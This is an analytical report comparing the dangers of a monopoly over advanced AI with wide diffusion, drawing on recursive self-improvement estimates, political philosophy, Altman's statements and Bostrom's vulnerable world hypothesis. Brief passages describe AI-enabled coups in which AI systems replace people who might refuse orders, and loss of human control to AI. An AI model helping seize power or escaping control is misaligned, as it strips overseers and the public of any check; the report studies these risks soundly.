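# Monopoly or diffused power over a transformative technology: which is more dangerous, and who would abuse it most

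## What it means to hold a monopoly over a transformative technology

A transformative technology is one that changes economic and military power at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Advanced artificial intelligence is the current candidate, since software that could do most of the mental work people now do would change how states earn money, govern and fight. Whoever controls such a technology may be able to decide who rules. People therefore disagree about whether the technology is more dangerous in one holder's hands or spread among many, and about whether autocracies, democracies, companies or small groups would abuse it most.

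Arguments about AI often confuse objections to a monopoly with objections to whoever would hold it. Someone who opposes a Chinese monopoly on advanced AI may object to China in particular or to any monopoly, and an American monopoly would resolve only the first objection.

A holder is any person, company, state or group that can decide how to use the technology. A monopoly exists when one holder has the technology at a level no rival can match. Under diffusion, many independent holders have it at a comparable level. An intermediate case is a small group of holders who are roughly level with one another and well ahead of everyone else. Five laboratories that a single government could requisition are independent holders in ordinary times, but perhaps a single holder in a crisis. If every country has last year's system but one country also has a system that can defeat it, that country still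 has a monopoly.

### The count depends on the layer

Deciding whether anyone has a monopoly over AI requires first specifying what they would control. It could be at least five things: the chips that do the computing, the trained models that run on them, access to those models, the income from them, or the authority to decide what they do.

No state has a monopoly on advanced chips. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes chip-making as a chain of essential steps in different countries, which no country could reproduce alone without a massive short-term loss of productivity. But one firm, ASML of the Netherlands, has a monopoly on the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips.

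A fairly small number of companies own trained models. Some developers publish a model's trained parameters, known as open weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run and alter the model, though such models have tended to trail the best private ones. A company can also rent its model to millions of people without giving them possession of it, and can still cut any of them off. *Extreme power concentration*, an overview by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that companies already use some models without releasing them to the public, and that access to the very best could become very limited.

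*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which people named the sum they would accept to give up chatbots. The answers imply that users gain substantially more from the technology than its makers earn. Some reformers want to spread the earnings as well, through distributed ownership, in which a large part of the population holds shares in the technology or in the income from it. Distributed ownership doesn't automatically bring control rights, the legal or practical power to decide what an asset does. A nurse whose pension fund owns a small stake in an AI company has a claim on its income but practically no say over its models.

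Authority may be the most concentrated layer. A company with a million shareholders can let a dozen people decide what its systems will do, and 80,000 Hours thinks that number could shrink further as AI systems replace employees. A government can also have authority over a model it neither built nor owns, because it can seize the model or forbid its use.

So "AI is concentrated" and "AI is widely shared" can both be true at the same time. Authority matters most in determining who could seize power. Models and chips come next, because they would still work for a holder who had cut everyone else off.

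### Abuse, accident and domination

Abuse is the deliberate use of the technology to seize, extend or entrench power over others, or to harm them on a large scale. This excludes accidents, such as a developer losing control of a system that then does damage nobody wanted. Such accidents may do enormous harm, and the number of developers affects how likely they are.

The distinction is less clear when power becomes concentrated without a plan. *Sense-making about extreme power concentration*, a post on an online forum, describes a spectrum of cases. Near one end, a cabal of politicians follows a ten-year plan to turn their country into a dictatorship. Near the other, competition pushes rivals to release superhumanly persuasive AI before anyone has built a defence, and power ends up in few hands although nobody intended it. Only the cabal commits abuse to gain its power, but whoever gains power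 in the unplanned case can begin abusing it right away.

A monopoly can harm people even if its holder never abuses it. Even a kind monopolist dominates others, in the sense that they are subject to a power that could interfere with them at will. The usual remedy is checks, meaning anything that can stop or punish the holder, such as elections, courts, rivals, the press, or people who refuse orders. The forum post groups checks into formal ones such as law, hard ones that exist because several actors have money and weapons, and soft ones such as access to information. Its most useful observation is that losing any of them makes the rest easier to lose. An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of power in which AI systems do work that once needed many human supporters, so it would remove the people who might refuse orders.

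Diffusion raises a different worry, and its seriousness depends on the offence-defence balance, which is how much harder or easier it is to defend against a use of the technology than to attack with it. Where attack is much easier, even a minor holder can do great harm.

### A monopoly of power is more than a monopoly of a market

A monopoly of power means that nobody can stop the holder, which is different from a market monopoly, where customers have no other seller. ASML has about as complete a market monopoly as exists, but it has no power to rule anyone, and the Dutch government can refuse it an export licence. A state might have no rival even if it kept its best systems secret and sold nothing, and so had no market share.

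Power today is a long way from that condition. According to 80,000 Hours, no country earns more than a quarter of world output and no company earns as much as 1%. An essay from Forethought describes how a company might get from one kind of monopoly to the other. The company automates its own research and pulls ahead, then buys up most of the world's AI computing power, lobbies for favourable rules or sabotages its competitors. For some months or years it controls nearly all the world's cognitive labour, adjusted for quality. But cognitive labour needs machines and buildings, and the rest of the world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital. A company that began with $1 trillion and had nine months before a competitor caught up would need to double its capital every month to overtake the rest of the world (nine doublings make $512 trillion). It would also need governments not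 to intervene. The essay calls growth that fast unlikely just after AI reaches human level and estimates a doubling time of about a year, though a later note calls the monthly pace more plausible if AI first improves itself well beyond human level.

The most extreme concentration of power is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful machine could each be a singleton, and it could contain an enormous variety of independent agents pursuing their own goals. A monopolist that still has to obey a court is not a singleton, but it could become one if its technological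 lead were decisive enough to stop others from catching up. Bostrom allows that a singleton could also grow out of shared values or a moral code that enforces itself.

### How a lead could feed on itself

Most technological leads fade as competitors hire the leader's engineers and take its product apart. AI might be an exception, because AI can increasingly do the kind of mental work that AI research requires. This could create a self-reinforcing lead, an advantage that grows because the technology helps its holder improve the technology. How much the lead grows depends on how the difficulty of making further improvements changes as the technology advances.

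Suppose two developers are on the same path, one six months ahead of the other, and capability doubles every year. Capability then grows by a factor of the square root of two in six months, so the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as the follower, both now and in ten years. Forethought makes the same point about economies. If American output is eight times British output and both grow at the same steady rate, American output stays eight times as large.

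If the growth rate rises with capability, a developer twice as capable improves at twice the proportional rate. Each developer's capability is then proportional to 1/(T−t), where t is the date and T is the date at which the formula goes to infinity for that developer. The ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's is the follower's remaining time until its T divided by the leader's.

| Follower's time left before T | Leader's time left before T | Leader's advantage |
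|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.5 years | 1.33 times |
| 1 year | 0.5 years | 2 times |
| 0.6 years | 0.1 years | 6 times |

The lead stays at six months throughout, but more happens in six months as the developers approach T. The advantage in the first row is 1.33, which is less than the 1.4 of steady doubling. It doesn't pass 1.4 until the follower is about 1.7 years from T, so somebody watching only the gap between the two developers would get little early warning.

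A head start can grow into a large lead even if growth never becomes infinite. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives the example of an accelerating curve, e^(t²), on which one group has a head start of one unit of time. That group is about 20 times ahead at t = 1 and about 150 times ahead at t = 2.

This assumes that both developers stay on the same curve, the follower learns nothing from the leader, neither depends on the other for supplies, and capability can be measured by a single number and converts directly into power. It also assumes that the curve holds until shortly before T. No real quantity becomes infinite, so growth must fall below the curve at some point. If the leader hits a ceiling, the follower reaches the same ceiling six months later, and the result depends on what the leader did in those six months.

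Forethought applies the 1/(T−t) form to whole economies and considers how trade and copying would affect a leader's growth. If other countries traded among themselves, a country with 25% of world output could not outgrow them, because growth in the bloc with 75% would accelerate faster. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to pull away. Copying is a more serious obstacle. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 drew on training techniques from American companies, and OpenAI made similar systems much easier to reproduce merely by announcing its o1 model with a graph of its performance. Physical production also spreads knowledge. For example, if American AI systems guide German workers in German factories, the new machines end up in Germany. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading AI country probably could outgrow everyone else, but only through a concerted effort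 to block such diffusion, and the author is unsure whether any country would make that effort.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that leaks and spying would disappear once AI systems replaced human staff, because no person would know the secrets. This is a fair point about spying, but a company that sells access to its model still gives competitors outputs they can use to train their own, however few people it employs.

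### Whether the feedback is strong enough yet

Cunningham and colleagues have made the most careful public attempt to measure the loop. They separate three ideas that people tend to blur together as "recursive self-improvement". A feedback loop exists whenever a system's outputs return as its inputs, which is true of most technologies. Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI systems can speed up AI progress without any growth in outside inputs such as researchers or computing power. An intelligence explosion, in their strict sense, means that capability goes to infinity in finite time.

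One test for self-sustaining acceleration uses algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level. If a 1% rise in efficiency raises the pace of further improvement by more than 1%, counting all feedback effects, progress accelerates by itself. If the pace rises by exactly 1%, growth is exponential, and with anything less, the growth rate falls over time. The 1/(T−t) curve corresponds to a 2% rise, a strong case of acceleration.

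To apply the test they multiply three numbers:

- **The return to research.** They put this at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year.
- **The response of capability to efficiency.** This comes to about 6.5 on a scale derived from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score.
- **The extra research effort that one more index point brings.** For the product to exceed 1, this has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

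For the loop to sustain itself, a new Claude model one point better than its predecessor would have to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the average gain so far at about 9% per point, by spreading a fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey over the 16 points that Claude models had gained since February 2025. They conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, and add that the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the true average lower still. But they think the gain per point has been rising, which an average doesn't show, so they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. The calculation is rough, and they admit to having almost no direct evidence for the third number, on which the answer depends.

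The loop could also stay weak because testing ideas takes chips, so a shortage of computing power would favour whoever owns the chips over whoever has the best algorithms. AI may also speed up only some parts of model-building, and the gains can run out. Code that already runs at 50% of its possible efficiency, for example, can at most double in efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" as a result, and a spurt might give one developer a lead that fades unless the developer makes it durable. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds to the model the delay before an improvement increases research capability. If that delay is a year, a six-month lead cannot compound much.

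Evidence from November 2026 suggests a stronger loop. METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's confidential research, interviewing people and studying data on unreleased models. According to the Romanian broadcaster Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare*, METR found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and estimated that AI might account for about 80% of the speed-up. It also judged that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the key stages of training. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, gives reasons for caution: Anthropic commissioned the study, redacted the evidence that METR had found most useful, and was about to sell shares to the public. Cunningham works at METR, so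 his estimate and this one are not fully independent. The speed-up also doesn't show that progress has become self-sustaining. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, but ordinary growth in computing power continued, and the test is what would happen if it stopped.

On 18 November OpenAI published figures on its AI agents, which Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) summarises. Between March and October, the agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI warned that part of the gain may reflect which tasks researchers chose to delegate. The agents handled 79% of the work of monitoring training runs on their own, but only 25% of the work of writing code for the systems that run finished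 models. Some researchers on GPT-6.2 Astra, the newest model, said they had developed ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding assistant, while those working on the later stages of training credited every idea they named to people. Wen (2026) surveyed the published research in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* and found systems that can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, improve how they make further ones, but no demonstration of reliably accelerating self-improvement.

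In late 2026 at least three developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are near the frontier, with Meta, xAI and Chinese companies behind them. Google, too, is working on recursive self-improvement (RSI). In the personal newsletter *2027*, therandomarchivist quotes its co-founder Sergey Brin as saying in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill". A monopoly over advanced AI is therefore still a forecast. One developer, or a state that takes one over, would have to pull away from others whose own research is also speeding up.

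## The case that any monopoly is the greater danger

Some people oppose a monopoly on advanced AI whoever would hold it, including their own government. They make four claims. First, no holder is reliably good, and holders change. Second, a holder without rivals has nobody to correct its mistakes. Third, such a holder dominates people even if it treats them well. Fourth, its rule might never end, whereas people can recover from most of the harm that many independent holders could do. The claim about domination would hold even if nothing bad ever happened, but the other three are predictions and could turn out false.

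### Good holders and their successors

James Madison wrote *Federalist 51* in 1788 to persuade New Yorkers to ratify the American constitution. "If men were angels, no government would be necessary," he wrote, and if angels governed, nobody would need to control the government. Since neither is true, he wanted the officials in each branch of government to have the means and a selfish motive to resist the other branches. Elections were the main control, but he thought experience had shown that they were not enough.

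Madison also considered something close to a benevolent monopoly, in which a hereditary or self-appointed ruler, independent of society, would protect minorities from the majority. He thought this protection precarious because such a ruler might just as easily side with an unjust majority or turn against everyone. The same is true of a well-meaning laboratory with a decisive lead, since being strong enough to protect everyone without their help would also make it strong enough to ignore them.

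People would also have to trust whoever came next. If seven people hold power in turn and each has a 90% chance of ruling decently, the chance that all seven do is 0.9⁷, or about 48%. Control of a company can change much faster than control of a dynasty. OpenAI's board removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and he returned within days. According to Clubic's *Il ne veut pas me laisser trop de pouvoir*, Altman thinks many founders of AI companies trust only themselves to build the technology because the stakes seem so high. At most one of them can be right, and outsiders have no good way to tell which.

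The arithmetic looks worse for diffusion. If fifty holders have the technology at once and each is 90% likely to be decent, the chance that all of them are decent is about 0.5%. So the risk of a bad holder counts against monopoly only if decent holders can restrain bad ones. Madison's branches could block each other, but he was dividing power inside a single government, which he said must first be able to control the governed. The *Federalist* essays as a whole argued against leaving the American states as loosely connected powers. *Federalist 51* therefore supports putting checks on a holder more than it supports having many holders.

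An opponent of monopoly can answer that checks inside a government work only while each part needs something from the others, such as money, soldiers or votes. If one part held the monopoly and its AI systems could do the work of all the others, it might not need their cooperation.

### Mistakes nobody else can correct

A rival can show people that the same job can be done better, and it gives dissatisfied people somewhere else to go. The economist Bryan Caplan, in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), thinks such comparisons contributed to the decline of communism. People in the Soviet bloc, including some of its leaders, could see that their neighbours were richer and freer, and they lost faith in the system. A world state would have no neighbours, so nobody living in it could make that comparison.

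Honest mistakes need outside correction too. If every hospital used the same developer's model, and that model underestimated a drug's side effects, no hospital would have another developer's model to check it against.

But rivals also cause mistakes by giving each other a reason to race. A monopolist has less reason to rush, so it can hold back a system until it is satisfied that the system is safe. OpenAI supports competition but concedes much of this. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in a post of 30 November 2026 that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September at a "real competitive cost", and that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards.

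There are two replies to this argument. First, somebody has to win the race to become a monopolist, so seeking a monopoly may cause the racing it was supposed to prevent. This reply fails if one developer already has a long lead or if a government merges the competitors. Second, competitors could slow down together. OpenAI has called in a post for shared standards so that more careful developers don't fall behind, according to Mint's *People must remain in control of future*. Such coordination would be the better solution, but it requires an agreement that competitors will keep.

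In this report's terms, racing to build AI mostly causes accidents rather than abuse. The danger of racing is therefore good reason to think a monopolist might build AI more carefully, but it gives little reason to think the monopolist would use AI more fairly. Rivals also can't correct a mistake that does all its damage at once.

### A kind master is still a master

The philosopher Philip Pettit builds his theory of freedom around a slave with a kind master. The master never interferes with the slave, whether by beatings or unwelcome orders, yet the slave still seems unfree. In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit explains this by the master's domination of the slave. One party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the powerful party to take account of the interests and opinions of the people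 affected.

Suppose one company's AI runs a country's payments, clinics and electricity grid, and the company is free to cut off anyone it likes. Even if it has never done so, a journalist who depends on those services has a reason to hesitate before criticising it. The company benefits from her caution without threatening her.

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend a rival theory of freedom, argue that freedom depends on how probable interference is. On their view, the journalist is almost completely free if the chance that the company will ever cut her off is one in a million. Pettit replies that a slave could then become freer by flattering the master, since flattery makes a beating less likely. That seems a good answer about the nature of freedom, but it leaves open how much domination to accept to avoid, say, an engineered pandemic.

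Pettit is also hard to use against monopoly because he condemns uncontrolled power, and a single authority can be controlled. A state that taxes everyone doesn't dominate its citizens if they control how it taxes them. To end domination, Pettit prefers setting up a legal authority that restrains the stronger party to giving the weaker party enough power to defend itself. By his standard, a monopoly could be acceptable if the public really controlled it. Diffusion could be terrible. If a hundred groups could each release a lethal virus, everyone would be subject to the uncontrolled power of all hundred.

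Thomas Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, objects that if the mere capacity to interfere is enough for domination, nobody is ever free, because enough people could always combine to oppress anyone. Five rival AI developers could combine, but they would have to agree first, and any of them could refuse or inform on the others, whereas a monopolist can act alone. It makes more sense to treat domination as a matter of degree, with a sole holder that nobody controls near the top of the scale.

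### Harm that never ends

Caplan estimates that totalitarian governments killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, but he worries more about a totalitarian government that lasts. Nazi Germany fell because it lost a war. Soviet and Chinese rule softened after Stalin and Mao died and less zealous men replaced them. New technology could prevent both outcomes. Life extension could keep the same leader in place, better surveillance and personality testing could keep doubters away from power, and a world government would have no foreign enemies to lose to.

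Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand years. His estimate drops to 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and rises to 25% if it falls to one. He admits that these numbers are guesses, but he thinks the risk is 250 times higher with a single country than with at least as many independent countries as now.

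Caplan wrote before today's AI systems existed, which could make it easier for a regime to become permanent. *AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that advanced AI could preserve a regime's goals digitally, with error correction, and enforce them indefinitely, so the regime wouldn't need a human successor who still believed in it.

A small chance of permanent harm can outweigh a large chance of temporary harm. If a harm has a constant yearly chance *r* of ending, it lasts 1/*r* years on average. A harm with a 10% chance of ending each year therefore lasts ten years on average, while a tyrannical regime with a 0.01% chance lasts ten thousand. A 1% risk of that regime amounts to 100 expected years of tyranny, ten times the expected length of the temporary harm even if the temporary harm is certain.

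The same calculation can favour monopoly, because a good order could be permanent too. Someone who expects a monopolist to establish lasting peace can multiply the benefit by ten thousand years. The best reply is that a good order has less need to make itself permanent. It can survive criticism and elections, which a tyranny often can't, so people can have most of its benefits and keep the ability to change it, which they will probably need. If the most enlightened government of 1700 had been able to fix its values forever, slavery might still be legal. This is a strong argument against locking in anyone's values, but it is weaker against a temporary monopolist that intends to give up its power. In that case, the problem is again whether to believe the monopolist's promise, and whether its successor would keep it.

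The case against monopoly is weakest in its claim that the harms of diffusion are repairable. People can recover from fraud, hacking and even most wars, but not from a weapon that kills nearly all of them. If diffusion puts such a weapon in many hands, the harm can be as permanent as a tyrant's. Diffusion can also be hard to reverse, since a developer can't take back a model's weights after publishing them. If both monopoly and diffusion could do permanent harm, the choice between them depends on which is more likely to do so and whether anything can make the weapon less deadly.

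### Altman's pluralism

Altman repeatedly argued against a single holder of AI between August and November 2026. In August, he said on the *Relentless* podcast that the current fight was over whether the world was heading for "AI authoritarianism or liberty", and he called control by one company or government "very, very bad" (News Anyway, *Sam Altman warns against AI power concentration, but leads a closed-model giant*, 2026). Later that month, he told the podcaster David Senra that fear of losing control of AI could itself lead to concentrated power, because frightened people would give up liberty for safety (Wheatley, *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in*, 2026).

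AI could go very badly if humans lost control of the future to it, or if power became concentrated in a single person or company, according to a 14 September post summarised in The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. Altman told a podcast interviewer that he believes in pluralism and that it wouldn't be good for his own company, OpenAI, to be the only one with the technology, NDTV reports. He added that it would be "very unstable" for one person, company or country to become far too powerful. He also told staff that an outcome in which one firm shuts out every rival would be "terrible", according to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals*.

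Altman made his most detailed argument in an interview with Politico, quoted in Republic World's *Accept Some Bad Things*. He said he understood but rejected the view that the technology is so dangerous that "a single lab in San Francisco should have it" and decide how to distribute the benefits. He called this "a completely unacceptable trade-off", even if it prevented every major hack and every scam, because he expects people to do orders of magnitude more good than bad with AI. He was contrasting OpenAI with Anthropic, its closest rival. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly asked for government regulation and an industry-wide slowdown, which is different from asking to be the only laboratory.

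Altman's argument works well for scams but less well for weapons, because a million good uses don't cancel out one use that kills a million people. He seems to agree, since he said in the same interview that he wouldn't accept "really catastrophic risk", such as a serious loss of control to AI, according to The Daily Beast's *AI Boss Makes Terrifying Proclamation*. His pluralism therefore depends on the assumption that wide access won't bring that kind of risk, which his opponents dispute.

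OpenAI repeated the case for competition in November in *People must remain in control of the future*, a post by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. The post credits competition with driving progress, giving people choice and helping to prevent "a concentration of power". It also proposes limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people.

Altman leads a company that gains from selling its models as widely as possible, so his view that wide access is good for the world is unsurprising. He owns no equity in OpenAI, according to NDTV, but a chief executive has other reasons to want his company to succeed. OpenAI has released some open-weight models but keeps its most powerful ones closed. In practice, Altman defends a system in which several companies sell access to models they still control, which spreads the use of AI much more widely than authority over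 it. His commercial interest doesn't make him wrong, but people who share his worry about concentration might reasonably want power spread more widely than he proposes.

Ramez Naam, a technologist and investor whose family lived under a dictatorship in Egypt, puts it more bluntly in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026): "Concentration of power is the greatest risk." He sees no natural monopoly in frontier AI and thinks defending critical infrastructure requires broad access to the technology. If he is right about natural monopoly, a monopoly would probably have to come from deliberate restrictions, including restrictions meant to improve safety.

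### Making diffusion survivable

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has proposed a way to keep power dispersed without leaving everyone exposed to attack. He calls it d/acc, where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. In *My techno-optimism* (2023) he argues that society should speed up the technologies that help people protect themselves, so that they don't need a protector powerful enough to rule them. He points to Switzerland, where mountains made defence easier and helped local self-government survive.

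The modern equivalents of mountains would include cleaner indoor air, early detection of new viruses, faster vaccines and software with a mathematical proof of its security. Buterin ran nine Twitter polls on advanced AI, and in each one most respondents preferred a ten-year delay to a monopoly by the company, government or international body named. His followers aren't representative of the public, but the result shows how little some technologists trust any proposed monopolist.

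Defences might not be ready in time, so Buterin's *d/acc: one year later* (2025) proposes legal liability for harm done with AI and, if that isn't enough, a "soft pause". Governments would be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Industrial-scale AI chips would need weekly signatures from three international bodies to keep running. The signatures would work for every chip or for none, so the bodies couldn't switch off only one company's chips.

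This design is meant to avoid a monopoly, since the three bodies could stop everyone's regulated chips but would gain no AI of their own. Its weakness is that a state with enough hidden, unregulated chips would be almost the only one still computing during the pause, and could end up with the monopoly that Buterin wants to avoid.

D/acc looks most promising in cybersecurity, where attack and defence use much the same tools. In *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (Cheeky Pint, 2026), Altman predicts that AI will uncover many more serious software vulnerabilities than people expect. He also thinks AI will make it practical to redesign operating systems and routers from scratch, which would have seemed insane two years earlier. Defenders may stay behind for longer against engineered diseases, because the human body can't be redesigned that quickly and protection depends on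 ventilation, vaccines and other things that take time to make and install.

### How experts rate the two dangers

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed experts on both dangers using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. The survey recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025. The experts considered 24 risks over a five-year horizon. For each risk within their expertise, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy.

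| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe if practices don't change (95% interval) | Chance with practical, cost-effective precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |

The experts rated power centralisation and weapons misuse about equally, and the intervals overlap too much to rank them reliably. When all the experts could pick three main concerns from the full list, the two most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%) and power centralisation (23.5%).

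The row on competition covers what Saeri and colleagues call competitive dynamics, a race among developers or states that makes them more likely to release unsafe systems. The experts thought it about as severe as power centralisation, but expected precautions to reduce it more. This somewhat supports the idea that competitors can slow down without merging, although the experts may have had other precautions in mind.

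The probabilities may be unreliable, because specialists in a risk tend to give higher probabilities of disaster than good general forecasters do, and people who worry about AI may be more willing to answer such a survey. The survey's definition of power centralisation also included unequal distribution of benefits, so an expert who gave it a high rating did not necessarily fear a dictator.

The study also does little to account for permanence. Its five-year horizon leaves out nearly all the harm that worries Caplan, and its scale puts permanent authoritarian rule in the same category as a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such rule might be closer in severity to more than 100 million deaths. An expert who thought permanent tyranny far worse than any other outcome on the list had no way to record that view. The experts also rated each risk separately, and did not estimate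 how much limiting the technology to one developer would reduce weapons misuse or increase the danger of tyranny.

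## The case that wide diffusion is the greater danger

People who fear diffusion more than monopoly argue that one bad or careless holder of a sufficiently destructive technology can ruin things for everyone, and that more holders make it more likely that at least one is bad or careless. They can believe this without thinking well of any monopolist.

### The urn of inventions

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided drawing one through luck rather than care.

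Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Suppose instead that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. A government could ban nuclear physics, but students would wonder why, and some would work it out. It could confiscate glass and batteries, but people would hide them. Some people would then destroy cities out of hatred, for ransom, or just to see what happened. In Bostrom's optimistic version, the survivors abandon their cities and live without electricity or glass, under police who may execute anyone they catch with banned materials.

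Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, the world can't reliably solve global coordination problems, and people have a wide range of motives. A few people would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly as a result. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

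He distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Easy nukes |
| 2a | A few powerful actors have an incentive to cause mass destruction | A nuclear first strike that the victim can't answer |
| 2b | Very many people have an incentive to do slight damage, which adds up | Much worse global warming |
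| 0 | A technology that seems worth using has a hidden, devastating flaw | A physics experiment that destroys the planet |

Type 1 is the clearest reason to fear diffusion. It depends on both how destructive the technology is and how easy it is to use. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could make a germ that kills billions, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years. Type 2a needs only two holders, so cutting the number of holders from a hundred to two wouldn't remove it.

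### Why Bostrom turns to policing and world governance

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe. The first is to stop technological development. Stopping all of it would itself be a catastrophe, but he favours avoiding especially dangerous research and developing protective technologies first.

The second is to change people's motives. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass murder whatever the penalty, which comes to over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. He estimates that halving that number would cut the risk by only 5–10%, because nobody knows how destructive the weapon would be. Given a weapon that lets an average person kill at least a million people, he treats the death toll as about equally likely to fall in each tenfold range between a million and everyone. There are nearly four such ranges. Halving the number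 of attackers offsets only a doubling of the weapon's destructiveness, which is 0.3 of a factor of ten, or about 8% of the whole span.

That leaves policing and global governance. To stop Type 1 attacks, a state would have to intercept anyone who began preparing one. Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI analyses the recordings in real time, and human officers investigate anything suspicious. He calculates that at $140 per person per year this would cost less than 1% of world output. Policing within countries would not stop states from attacking each other, and any state that refused to police its citizens would give attackers a refuge. So he also wants a global authority that can make states cooperate when the danger is extreme, a role that a single dominant superpower could in theory fill.

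Both would need to exist in advance, because a surveillance system takes years to build, while somebody might use a dangerous discovery within days or hours of a scientist publishing it.

According to a summary of Hanson (2018) in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable to scenarios like easy nukes, and warns against relying too much on governance. Bostrom accepts that his argument for surveillance and global governance is only about as strong as the hypothesis is probable. His urn metaphor illustrates how bad a black ball would be, but provides no evidence that the urn contains one.

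### One optimist can decide for everyone

Even well-meaning holders of a technology can cause a disaster if any one of them can act alone. In 1859 many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia, but only the landowner Thomas Austin thought it worth doing. The rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain why well-meaning people who act independently are likely to take harmful steps often. Suppose several people want what is best for everyone, and any of them can take a step that affects them all. Each estimates the step's value, with some error, and acts if the estimate is positive. The most optimistic person therefore decides for the group, and the highest of many estimates is usually too high.

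Suppose the true value of the step is −1, and each person's error follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Each person then has about a 16% chance, *p*, of wrongly thinking the step worthwhile. The chance that at least one of *N* people makes this mistake is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, or about 50% with four people, 82% with ten and 97% with twenty.

A developer can publish a model's weights without other developers' agreement. If twenty developers each have a model that could help someone make a pathogen, and nineteen keep theirs private, the twentieth can still publish its own.

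The calculation assumes that people's errors are independent, that their motives are good, and that the step has the same value whoever takes it. If all twenty developers relied on the same safety tests, they would tend to make the same mistakes, so adding developers would raise the risk by less than calculated. Selfish motives would probably raise the risk, because the developer that expects to profit most from publishing has a reason to overlook the dangers.

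A group can avoid the curse without a monopoly. In 1974 American microbiologists suspended research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could agree on safety guidelines at a conference the following year. In the model, a majority vote does almost as well as knowing the true value, but a vote only helps if the losers respect the result. Requiring everyone's consent creates the opposite problem to the curse, because the most pessimistic member can block a good decision, just as any permanent member of the UN Security Council can veto a resolution.

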